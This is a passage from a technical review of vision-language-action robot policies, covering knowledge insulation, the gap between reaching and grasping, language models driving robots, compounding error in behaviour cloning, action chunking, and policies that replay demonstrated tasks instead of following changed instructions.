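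Policies with an action expert, such as π0, have a further problem. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, π0's maker, studied it in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. The action expert starts with random parameters, so its output is meaningless at first. Training uses a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. The gradient passes back from the expert into the VLM, so unreliable early gradients alter a model that has already learned from a huge amount of web data. In one example, an operator told a π0 policy to put a spoon in the bin, and the robot picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

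Driess and colleagues tested one possible fix, freezing the VLM and training only the expert, and the resulting policies scored 0%. A VLM that hasn't been trained on robot data doesn't represent the details needed to control an arm, such as exactly where a gripper is relative to a drawer handle.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the VLM learn from robot data by another route. Let θ stand for the VLM's parameters, φ for the expert's, and h(θ) for the VLM's intermediate results, which the expert reads. The training loss has two parts:

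L = L_tokens(θ) + L_flow(φ, h(θ))

The first part of the loss trains the VLM to predict the operator's movements as tokens, as RT-2 does, and to answer ordinary questions about images. The second is π0's flow-matching loss on continuous movements. Without insulation, gradients from both parts change θ. Insulation treats h as a fixed input when computing the second part's gradient, so the expert's errors change only φ. The VLM still learns about the robot, but only from the tokens. At run time, the software uses the fast expert and ignores the token output.

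π0 itself has only the second part of this loss, so all its VLM learned about the robot came through the expert. It needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to reach similar performance at clearing a table. A token-only policy called π0-FAST followed instructions well but took twice as long to clear the table, because producing one second of movement took it about 750 milliseconds. The insulated policy also did best at putting household items into a drawer in rooms missing from its data, a task at which the other policies often failed to open the drawer.

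The gains were smaller elsewhere. On tabletop tasks with a Franka arm, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. On a simulated benchmark of long tasks, the insulated policy reached 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for a competing method.

Driess and colleagues also found that co-training on web data mattered most when the robot had to handle objects missing from its robot data. With web data included, policies without the gradient block could also follow instructions well. The November 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes insulation as a refinement that applies across the main ways of producing continuous actions.

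Both remedies protect knowledge that the VLM already had. The tasks in these tests, such as clearing tables, folding shirts or filling drawers, all resembled something in the demonstrations. Driess and colleagues called their policy's instruction-following "still far from perfect" and did not claim that insulation added any movements.

### Reaching for the right object and failing to move it

If web data informs the choice of object and robot data informs the movement, a policy in an unfamiliar situation should often go to the right place and then fumble. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces INT-ACT, a test suite that measures object choice and movement separately. Its 50 simulated tasks, almost all of the form "put this on that", use the WidowX arm, the type OpenVLA controlled at the kitchen sink. The tasks vary the objects, wording and clutter, and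 each policy attempted each one 72 times.

The team recorded three things: whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment ("intention"), whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. These are the averages over all the tasks:

| Policy | Intention (%) | Grasp (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0's design, trained only on WidowX data | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
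| π0, released model fine-tuned on WidowX data | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base (no VLM) | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Octo Small (no VLM) | 31.5 | 13.9 | 1.6 |

Three of the four policies built on a VLM went to the right object more than 80% of the time, but all four completed fewer than half of the tasks. The intention measure also counts a gripper that passes near the right object on its way somewhere else, so the true gap may be narrower.

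Fang and colleagues conclude that VLMs give policies a general idea of what to do, but that the policies can't reliably turn it into movement. Their scores complicate this, because the gap between intention and success is also large on the original, familiar tasks. The best policy on those tasks had an intention score of 100% and a success rate of 68%. With an unfamiliar object to pick up, the figures were hardly worse, at 91% and 66%. With an unfamiliar place to put the object, success fell to 44%. How difficult an object was to handle mattered more than whether it was new. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which was absent from their fine-tuning data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it.

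A result from Fang and colleagues is better evidence that recognition and movement are not separate in these policies. They kept the object the same and changed only where the robot should put it, and grasp success changed by up to 40% in some cases. A policy with a separate, reusable skill for grasping carrots would grasp a carrot equally well whether it was going on a plate or on a wheel.

INT-ACT also provides evidence about the damage that action training does. Fang and colleagues asked PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, simple questions about the test instructions and objects before any robot training, and it correctly answered many about things the robot policies later got wrong. Magma was still sensitive to some changes in wording, even though it is trained on vision-language data as well as robot data. Its success rate hardly fell when the team reworded the verbs (29% to 27%), but it halved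 when they added a phrase such as "not the towel" (28% to 14%).

### Does a better VLM make a better policy?

If a policy's knowledge of movement comes from robot data, a more capable VLM should help the policy less than the VLM's test scores suggest. Wei, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *LexiconVLA* that stronger VLM ability "does not reliably translate into better control", citing *VLM4VLA* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). Zhang and colleagues turned nine VLMs, ranging from about 2 to 31 billion parameters, into robot policies in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each. They trained all nine on the same robot recordings and tested them in three simulated environments.

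In Calvin, one of the three environments, the VLMs that were better at answering questions about images also made better policies. There was no apparent relationship in the other two. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, scored highest in SimplerEnv, the simulator INT-ACT builds on, with 60% against 45% for the largest model, but it came last in Calvin. The exact SimplerEnv ranking is uncertain because the scores rest on 96 trials per model and the team reported each model's best result across several settings. Still, a strong general link between VLM ability and control would have shown up more consistently.

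Zhang and colleagues also trained VLMs further on skills that sound useful for robots, such as pointing at a location or judging distances. One VLM improved by about 60% on questions about robot recordings. None of the policies built on these VLMs beat the policy built on the original, and most were slightly worse.

The bottleneck was how the models process images. Freezing the visual encoder during robot training cut the SimplerEnv score of one PaliGemma policy from 55% to 13%, while freezing the word representations made little difference. The researchers then trained a VLM's visual encoder to predict movements from real robot images before building the policy. With the encoder then kept frozen, the policy scored 46% instead of 28%. Grasping a cup requires locating its rim to within a few millimetres, but training on web captions rarely rewards that precision, because a network can caption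 a photograph of a cup by recognising the cup.

Pretraining the VLM still matters. Policies that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch performed very poorly in Calvin and SimplerEnv, much as RT-2 did when it was trained from scratch. However, all of their tests were in simulation, and none of the VLMs they used was close in ability to the leading commercial models of 2026.

A stronger model does seem to help when it chooses among movements. In Wei and colleagues' system, a VLM splits an instruction into short steps, and a separate policy carries them out. When they changed only the VLM, success on eight tasks that the policy had not trained on rose from 27.5% with the weakest VLM to 35.5% with the strongest. Success on familiar tasks hardly changed.

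### Language models that drive robots directly

By late 2026, general language models were controlling robots better than the account so far predicts for models that learned mostly from text and images. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has language models operate physical robot arms in its laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads that test with 79, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the firm is already adding harder tasks. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test in which leading models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces new scenes with different rooms and lighting, so it can get better at a task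 without any change to its parameters.

Other tests on physical robots support the same conclusion. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI system had done in that test before, and the T-shirt task had seen 143 failed attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across several benchmarks and puts language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

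One explanation is that web training data contains knowledge about movement, but behaviour cloning doesn't use it. Web text includes instructions for tying knots, as well as geometry, physics and a great deal of computer code. A model that knows where the cloth is, which way the axes point and how long a centimetre is can calculate a wiping path. RT-2's prompt names the task but doesn't explain the eight numbers RT-2 must output, so the model has to infer their meaning from the demonstrations. RT-2 also has to answer at once, while a language model can reason first, look at the result and try again.

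The other explanation is the control interface, meaning the software between the model and the motors. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Claude plays robotics* by giving the same models several ways to control the same robots. When the models moved a simulated Franka arm step by step, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, even though the simulator paused while they thought. They did far better when they supervised a VLA policy that proposed the movements, although the pair still did worse than the VLA policy alone. The strongest models did help on tasks that the VLA policy could not do alone. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position, and the team concluded that the models needed a pretrained policy to handle its balance. A score in a humanoid test therefore measures the model together with whatever software turns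 its commands into movements.

Further evidence for the interface comes from RoboColiseum, a simulated test (covered in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*). The test's designers connected four leading models to the robots through the same control software, then removed parts of it. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier actions, GPT-6 Astra fitted blocks into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four, and kept repeating the same placing movement when it failed.

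All four models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and judging space, but did worse than the best of them at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one trial a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When a person added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so it could make the right movement but didn't choose it unprompted.

The interface cannot be the whole explanation, because XDOF's score doubled in two months on the same 16 tasks when the main change was a newer model. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, putting a more capable VLM into a cloned policy often brought no improvement. These results suggest that RT-2's limit comes from attaching a VLM to a robot by copying demonstrations, and that web data contains more useful information about movement than RT-2 could use. The comparison is loose, since the commercial models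 are far larger than Zhang and colleagues' VLMs and their makers may have trained them on robot control. The commercial models are also slow. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes long delays between commands to the models' thinking time and internet speeds, and a delay that hardly matters when placing a block could ruin a movement that needs steady pressure.

A cleaner experiment would test one model twice on a task that no demonstration covered, such as wiping, first after fine-tuning it on demonstrations and then by having it control the same arm through written commands. None of these studies did that.

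## Why does copying successful demonstrations give no guidance elsewhere?

A robot that learns by copying can fail to wipe a table for two different reasons. If operators demonstrated wiping, the policy may start well but then drift, straying a little further from the recorded motion with each movement until the cloth slides over the edge. If nobody demonstrated wiping, the policy has no recorded motion to follow. Robotics papers often discuss both under the heading of "distribution shift", a mismatch between the situations in the training data and the ones the robot meets, but the two problems need different fixes. More recordings of wiping should reduce drift, but even a thousand more recordings of picking up cans would not give the robot an example of wiping.

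### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of drift can grow with the square of a task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem with its conditions. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). The error rate ε is the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator met. The argument runs like this:

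1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the demonstrator would have done, so it meets only the kinds of situation found in the recordings.
2. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration went. The error rate ε describes only the demonstrator's situations, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of up to T.
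4. The extra cost, compared with the demonstrator, is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100 steps and an error rate ε of 0.001, the robot has up to a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, so the bound is 10 spoiled steps. If the robot got back on course immediately after every mistake, each one would spoil at most one step and the total would be Tε, or 0.1, a hundred times less. The figure of 10 assumes that mistakes come early. If the chance is 0.001 at every step, later mistakes have fewer steps left to spoil, and the sum comes to about 5. But Ross and colleagues cite problems that reach the full T²ε, so no proof can lower the bound for every task.

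At 50 commands a second, 100 steps take two seconds. After 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, the bound allows failure at every step, so it gives no guarantee. Robots can fold laundry for much longer than that, so they must be able to continue after many of their mistakes.

Ross and colleagues also show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the total extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uTε. This grows only in proportion to the task's length if the demonstrator can recover within a few steps. However, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Cloning doesn't train on those situations or measure the error there unless someone goes back and records the right action for each of them.

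### When length stops mattering, and when errors explode

Longer tasks may be no riskier when actions come from a fixed list, as words do in a language model. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes recent results of this kind for policies trained with the logarithmic loss, as RT-2 and OpenVLA are. This is partly because longer demonstrations supply more training examples. A hundred demonstrations of 100 steps give 10,000 examples, and demonstrations twice as long give 20,000. If the error rate ε falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, doubling the task length T halves ε, and Tε, the upper limit on the chance of any mistake, stays the same. This works only if the whole task is worth a fixed amount however long it takes, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and if one network handles every step,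 so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn. The network must also be able to match the demonstrator's choices exactly.

Robot movements break that last condition. If the right shift is 3.27 millimetres, a good policy may output 3.26, but it will almost never output exactly 3.27. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of tasks, a learner's error after n examples can be as small as 1/n while its chance of an exact match is still zero. The older theorem counts every inexact match as a mistake, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. We therefore need to know what happens after the robot makes a small error.

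Their main theorem concerns systems that sound easy to control, where the effects of a nudge die away whether or not the demonstrator is in charge, and the demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way. Any method that learns a simple policy from demonstrations alone will, on some of these systems, produce one that does far worse in use than its training error suggests. A simple policy here is one that responds smoothly to the current situation, ignores the past, and adds the same amount of randomness everywhere, if it adds any. The gap grows by at least 5% per step until it reaches a ceiling. Ignoring constant factors, and unless the ceiling is reached first, that multiplies the training error by at least about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200.

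Some systems are unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm, which falls unless someone keeps correcting it. In the worst cases, the error can double at each step, and no policy learned only from the demonstrations can avoid this, however complicated it is.

These theorems prove that such systems exist, but they don't show that cloths and tables behave like them. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the demonstrations scatter widely enough around the ideal path, and the demonstrator corrects disturbances, plain cloning accumulates error only in proportion to the task's length. In one of their simulations, on their hard system, the policy got worse in use during training even as its error on held-back demonstrations fell. The bins that RT-2 and OpenVLA use don't prevent this compounding, because rounding a movement to the nearest bin introduces a small error that can grow like any other.

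Goyal (2026) tracked how errors grow in twelve simulated manipulation tasks in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. He nudged one movement by about as much as a trained policy typically misses, then measured how far the run drifted from an undisturbed one, usually over 24 steps. Most measurements were too small or too noisy to classify, but in the rest, errors often grew and seldom shrank. In demonstrations of picking up a can, errors typically grew 0.9% per step, or about 24% over the whole window. In demonstrations of fitting a square nut on a peg, they typically grew about 50% over the window. This growth is much slower than in the theorem's worst case, and most of it came in the first few steps.

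Letting the policy observe the scene again after every movement seldom made its errors shrink instead of grow. Goyal's explanation is that cloning "constrains little about what the policy does once it has drifted". A person who sees the cloth heading for the edge pulls it back, but a cloned policy does so only if it learned to from its recordings or by luck.

### How far action chunks help

Action chunks, the runs of movements that π0 outputs at once, are the usual way to limit drift. A two-armed robot may make 3,000 movements in a minute. If it carries out 25 of them before taking a new picture, the policy makes only 120 decisions. In the T²ε formula, this 25-fold cut in T would lower the bound 625-fold if ε stayed the same, but ε also rises because a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single movement.

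Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a version of the argument for continuous movements. If the system damps errors by itself, fairly short chunks are enough to stop the error from growing with the length of the task. The robot must carry out the chunk, since predicting 50 movements and using only the first gives no such protection. The damping often comes from the arm's own controller, which steers the gripper to whatever position the policy asks for. That controller can correct the gripper's position, but it can't stand a knocked-over cup upright again. Zhang and colleagues write that chunking is "not a silver bullet", and Goyal's measurements suggest that the damping they assume is uncommon on manipulation tasks.

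Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. They compared chunks with policies that choose a new movement at every step but work from an older image. Those policies make as many decisions as ever. These are some of the success rates from two simulated benchmarks:

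| Success rate (%) | Single movements, current image | Chunks | Single movements, older image | Single movements, image of random age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero, 10 tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Chunks beat single movements everywhere, but on Libero using an old image worked about as well. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on Libero did just as well when it worked from older images. An older image dates from before the robot's latest errors, so it looks more like the demonstrations. Old images also help with pauses. When operators opened a drawer, they paused briefly once the gripper reached the handle. The picture hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that has only the current image cannot tell whether it has waited long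 enough. An image from ten steps earlier, with the arm still on its way, helps the policy judge roughly how long it has waited. On the harder benchmark, a single fixed delay was not enough. Lazzati and colleagues think that chunks also gain from combining predictions made at several times.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) put more weight on memory in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They trained policies on demonstrations from automated experts. When the expert reacted only to the current scene, the best policy on their four simulated tasks looked again after every movement. Long chunks of actions helped when the expert relied on something outside the current picture, as people do, but the benefit disappeared once the policy received a long enough history of images.

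This conflicts with a result from Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped at hanging a tool even when the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small training set, or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time, explains the difference. If dataset size matters, drift should be a bigger problem for a policy fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations than for one trained on thousands of hours. Either way, long chunks slow the robot's reactions, and a chunk of 50 movements copied from demonstrations of picking up cans is still suited only to that task.

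### A task with no examples

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, writes the cloning loss as an average over recorded pairs of an observation and an action, so a situation that nobody recorded has no effect on it. Suppose two policies behave identically in every recorded situation, but no recording shows a table being wiped. When told to wipe the table, one policy presses the cloth down and slides it, while the other throws it at the wall. Their losses are equal, so the training data give no basis for preferring the one that wipes.

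Training still affects what the policy does in situations it was never shown, because the network uses the same parameters for every task. Each adjustment that improves picking up cans also changes what the network would do if someone asked it to wipe. That behaviour depends on how the network generalises from its examples.

A small example shows how much freedom that leaves. Suppose operators picked up cups from four spots on a shelf, numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3 and ten centimetres apart. The gripper should go wherever the cup is, so the right rule is f(x) = x. But the rule

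g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits the recordings just as perfectly, because the extra term is zero at all four spots. With a cup at 1.5, f sends the gripper to 1.5, while g sends it to about 2.06 and misses by nearly six centimetres. With a cup at 5, f is still right and g sends the gripper to 125, which is twelve metres past the cup.

Because of their design and training, neural networks tend to learn smooth rules that look more like f, so they usually do well between their examples. This tendency can produce the right movement when that movement lies among the demonstrated ones, like a reach to a cup halfway between two familiar spots. It can also work when the pieces are familiar and only the pairing is new, as when RT-2-X put an apple on a plate after learning to move apples near plates.

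A policy might even be able to wipe a counter without being shown how, if operators had dragged enough objects along the counter and the network treated "wipe" as similar to the instructions for those runs. Wiping up a light spill wouldn't require precise pressure. But someone has to test this on the robot, because a policy that can wipe and one that can't may do equally well on held-out recordings of other tasks.

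Sometimes there is no reliable way to choose actions for situations missing from the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example, illustrated here with a tilting tray. Suppose a robot has to keep a tray level, and the tray behaves in one of two ways. Either any tilt grows by a tenth at each step, or it flips to the other side and grows by a tenth at each step. The demonstrator always keeps the tray level, so the recordings are identical in both cases and show no tilt or correction.

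A learned policy might respond to a tilt of x with a correction of kx, where k is a fixed number. One step later, the tilt is (1.1 + k)x if the tray keeps tilting the same way, and (k − 1.1)x if its tilt flips direction. Setting k to −1.1 removes the first tray's tilt but more than doubles the second's. If k is 0, both tilts grow by a tenth. No value of k stops both tilts from growing, and the demonstrations don't show which tray the robot is holding.

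A policy with a memory could solve this by trying one correction, seeing which way the tray moved, and then cancelling the tilt. OpenVLA couldn't do this because it receives only the current image. A more careful version of the same construction underlies the theorem about 5% growth per step. Drift and missing behaviour are connected here because even a slight slip takes the policy to a state where its recordings hold no information about the right response.

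### What the successes leave out

RT-1's demonstrations, which RT-2 also learned from, were all successful. Leaving out failures avoids teaching the robot to copy them, but it also removes information the robot may need.

Recoveries are the most obvious thing missing from successful demonstrations. Skilled operators rarely let the cloth snag on a mug, so their recordings hold few examples of freeing it. Some recoveries are still recorded, as when an operator fumbles a grasp and then succeeds. Zhang and colleagues suggest producing more on purpose by adding random jolts to the robot's movements in some of the demonstrations. The demonstrator corrects for each jolt, and the recording keeps the demonstrator's intended command without the jolt. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert. The training data must also include ordinary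 runs, because a policy trained only on jolted runs learns from situations that are all slightly off the right path.

Jolts show the policy more situations near the demonstrated path, but they don't show it which mistakes are serious. Cloning raises the probability of the recorded action, which lowers the probability of the others, whether they are harmless or disastrous. Suppose every operator picked up a wine glass by the stem. Holding it by the bowl would also work, and squeezing the rim would break it, but the loss doesn't distinguish between these grips because neither appears in the data. Discarding failures also hides risk. If an operator's way of hanging a tool works seven times in ten and the team deletes the other three runs, the method appears to always work in the remaining data.

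The recordings contain some evidence of what each action led to, because the next image shows it. Plain cloning uses that image only as another situation with another action to copy, so the network is never trained to predict an action's result or judge whether it was good. Adding an expert who corrects the policy as it works does not by itself change this. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that such methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions". The expert's corrections show what to do instead, but a correction after a near miss counts the same as one after a broken glass.

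For the same reason, cloning gives a policy no signal for doing better than the people it copies. When operators pause at the drawer handle, the policy lowers its loss by pausing too, even if the robot could have pulled the drawer open immediately. A clone can sometimes be steadier than its operators, because their random slips differ from run to run and partly cancel out in training. But if every operator opened the drawer slowly, the data cannot show that a quicker pull would have worked. To find that out, the robot has to try it and receive some score for the result.

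## Do these policies follow the instruction or replay a familiar movement?

In the cup example, two rules fit the same recordings but sent the gripper to different places everywhere else. Instructions can create the same ambiguity. If "pick up the apple" always came with nearly the same reach, a policy that repeats that reach whenever it gets the instruction fits the recordings as well as one that locates the apple. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it relies on a pattern in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. Shortcuts matter most for new arrangements and new combinations, where the policy already has the movements it needs and only has to choose the right one.

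### Two scenes with an apple and a can

Suppose operators recorded two tasks at one table, always with the apple 20 centimetres left of centre (−20) and the can 20 centimetres right of it (+20). For "pick up the apple" the gripper went to −20, and for "pick up the can" it went to +20. Two rules reproduce this:

- Look up: "apple" means −20 and "can" means +20.
- Find: locate the named object in the image and go there.

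Both rules match every recording, so their cloning loss is the same. If we swap the objects and ask for the apple, the second rule goes to +20, but the first goes to −20, where the can now is. If a policy following the first rule uses its camera to steer the last few centimetres, it will pick up the can neatly.

Recordings of the swapped scene would give the two rules different losses. "Pick up the apple" would then go with −20 in half the runs and +20 in the other half. Because the words are the same in both scenes, a rule that uses only the words can at best give each reach a probability of 0.5, so its loss stays higher than that of the rule that finds the apple. Any number of extra recordings of the first scene would leave the two losses equal.

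Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, give a general version of this argument. Let s be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the operator's movement, and let k(ℓ) be the demonstrated instruction that the network represents most like ℓ. Looking up a movement fits the recordings whenever

p(a | s, ℓ) ≈ p(a | k(ℓ))

for the scenes and instructions in them. The left side is what cloning trains the policy to reproduce, and the right side leaves out the scene. The formula also predicts what happens with an unfamiliar instruction: the policy carries out the demonstrated task whose instruction is closest.

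Camera images can allow a similar shortcut. If each layout in the training data always came with a single task, the image alone would identify the task, and a policy could fit the data without using the instruction.

### One sentence for thousands of images

Robot recordings make both shortcuts easy to learn. A one-minute run at 50 commands a second supplies 3,000 observation-action pairs but only one instruction. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this imbalance teaches the action expert to predict movements from the images alone, and that this causes the damage to the VLM that Driess and colleagues' gradient block prevents.

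LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in most of the tests that follow, shows how narrow the data can be. It has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 demonstrations of each task. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In the other three groups, a policy can usually identify the task from either the instruction or the layout.

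### What happens when the right movement changes

Xueyang Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO in 2025 to test whether policies had memorised LIBERO. Some of its changes leave the right movement alone, such as rewording the instruction or altering how an object looks. Others call for a different movement. Two objects trade places under the same instruction, or the instruction names a different object or goal. Chen and colleagues ran the official LIBERO versions of π0.5 and of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 on these changes, with 500 attempts for each change in each group. These are the averages over the four groups:

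| Success rate (%) | Familiar tasks | Reworded | New look | Swapped positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |

A single robustness score would blur this split. The policies handled new wording almost perfectly and mostly failed once the right movement changed.

Chen and colleagues first had to fix the benchmark. The released code took the instruction from a file name, so on reworded and changed tasks the policy received the old instruction while the software graded it on the new one. To check their fix, they wrote a simple program that read the instruction and knew where every object was. On the changed tasks in the Object group, where π0.5 scored 11%, the program succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, so the tasks were possible.

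They then looked at what π0.5 did instead, in 381 further trials with targeted changes. An annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks. The robot replayed familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials. It repeated the original task in 52%, carried out another demonstrated task in 15%, and combined pieces of familiar behaviours in about 1%. It did, or nearly did, what the change required in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%. GR00T-N1.7 replayed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same trials. A second annotator labelled 117 of the π0.5 trials and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the robot was replaying.

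The 69% is an underestimate of the problem because the familiar movement could still be correct under two of the changes. Without those two, the share is 87% of 291 trials.

The trials also rule out two simpler explanations, that the policy ignores language and that it repeats a fixed path. In the Goal group, when the team changed several parts of the instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials, so the words were affecting its choice. When the team moved the target 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it correctly in 25 of 30 trials. In nine trials, they put the wrong object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 centimetres. All nine times, the gripper tracked the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. Chen and colleagues call this pattern instruction-action binding, in which the instruction selects a familiar task and the camera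 guides its execution.

### Changing the choice from inside the network

Chen and colleagues also examined the intermediate results that π0.5's VLM passes to the action expert. They took 45 Goal trials in which the robot carried out the wrong demonstrated task, and compared the intermediate results in each with those that the ten standard instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45, the closest match came from the instruction for the task the robot went on to perform. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

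They also overwrote the intermediate results while the robot was working. At every decision, the action expert received results computed from another task's instruction and opening image, while the real scene and instruction stayed the same. Across 50 pairs of tasks, with four trials each, the gripper ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 without the substitution. With GR00T-N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200 trials.

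No trial completed the other task. The substitution also replaced the live camera view with one old image, so the policy had no live visual feedback. That loss alone could explain why successful trials at the original task fell from 200 to none, so the direction of movement is the informative result. A milder version kept the current image and changed only the instruction, for a single decision. It too shifted the predicted movement towards the recordings of the substituted task.

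### Other ways to break the habit

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded more bluntly in *LIBERO-Plus* that policies tend to ignore instructions completely. They tested ten policies with seven kinds of change to LIBERO: the layout, the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background and image noise. Their benchmark has 10,030 tasks. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as with the real one in the Object group but much worse in the Long group. When the team changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

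The blank-instruction result makes sense in the Object group, where the layout already identifies the task. It does not carry over to Goal, where Chen and colleagues found that changing the instruction's wording triggered other tasks. Policies seem to rely on whichever cue was enough to identify the task in training.

The largest drops in LIBERO-Plus had other causes. π0 fell from 94% to 16% when the camera moved, and to 7% when the arm started in a different pose. A moved camera doesn't change what the arm has to do, so that failure comes from narrow visual experience. Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs. Its score rose from 56% to 93% with moved cameras, but only from 22% to 30% with changed starting poses.

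Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, weakened the link between object and place in steps. Their simulated arm receives the instruction "grasp the" followed by one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. At first each object stays within its own small patch of the table, much as in LIBERO. Later the patches grow, and finally the objects can be anywhere. The team trained SmolVLA, a compact policy with 450 million parameters, at each level and ran 100 trials:

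| Where each object could appear | Success (%) | Grasped any object (%) | Ended within 5 cm of the right object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own patch, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Own patch, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Own patch, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm table | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose track of which object to grasp. The middle two rows don't fit this conclusion well, because in them the gripper nearly always ended beside the right object but often failed to grasp anything, much like the reaching and fumbling in INT-ACT.

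A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They kept the small patches but let each object appear in only three of the five during training, then tested it in the other two. Success fell from 44% to 0%. The gripper ended beside the right object in 2% of trials, down from 100%, but still grasped something in 31%. SmolVLA had seen every object and every patch in training but could not combine them in new ways.

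They also report that, with objects anywhere on the table, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA's success rate at 1% to 2% and raised π0.5's only from 4% to 6%. This is weak evidence about the effect of more data, because training ended before the policies had seen all of the larger dataset. It ran for 30,000 steps of 128 examples, about 3.8 million in total, while 100,000 demonstrations of 50 moments each contain 5 million. The team also froze π0.5's visual encoder, a choice that badly hurt a policy in the *VLM4VLA* experiments. With a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA still succeeded only 15% of the time, so grasping at arbitrary positions was itself a problem.

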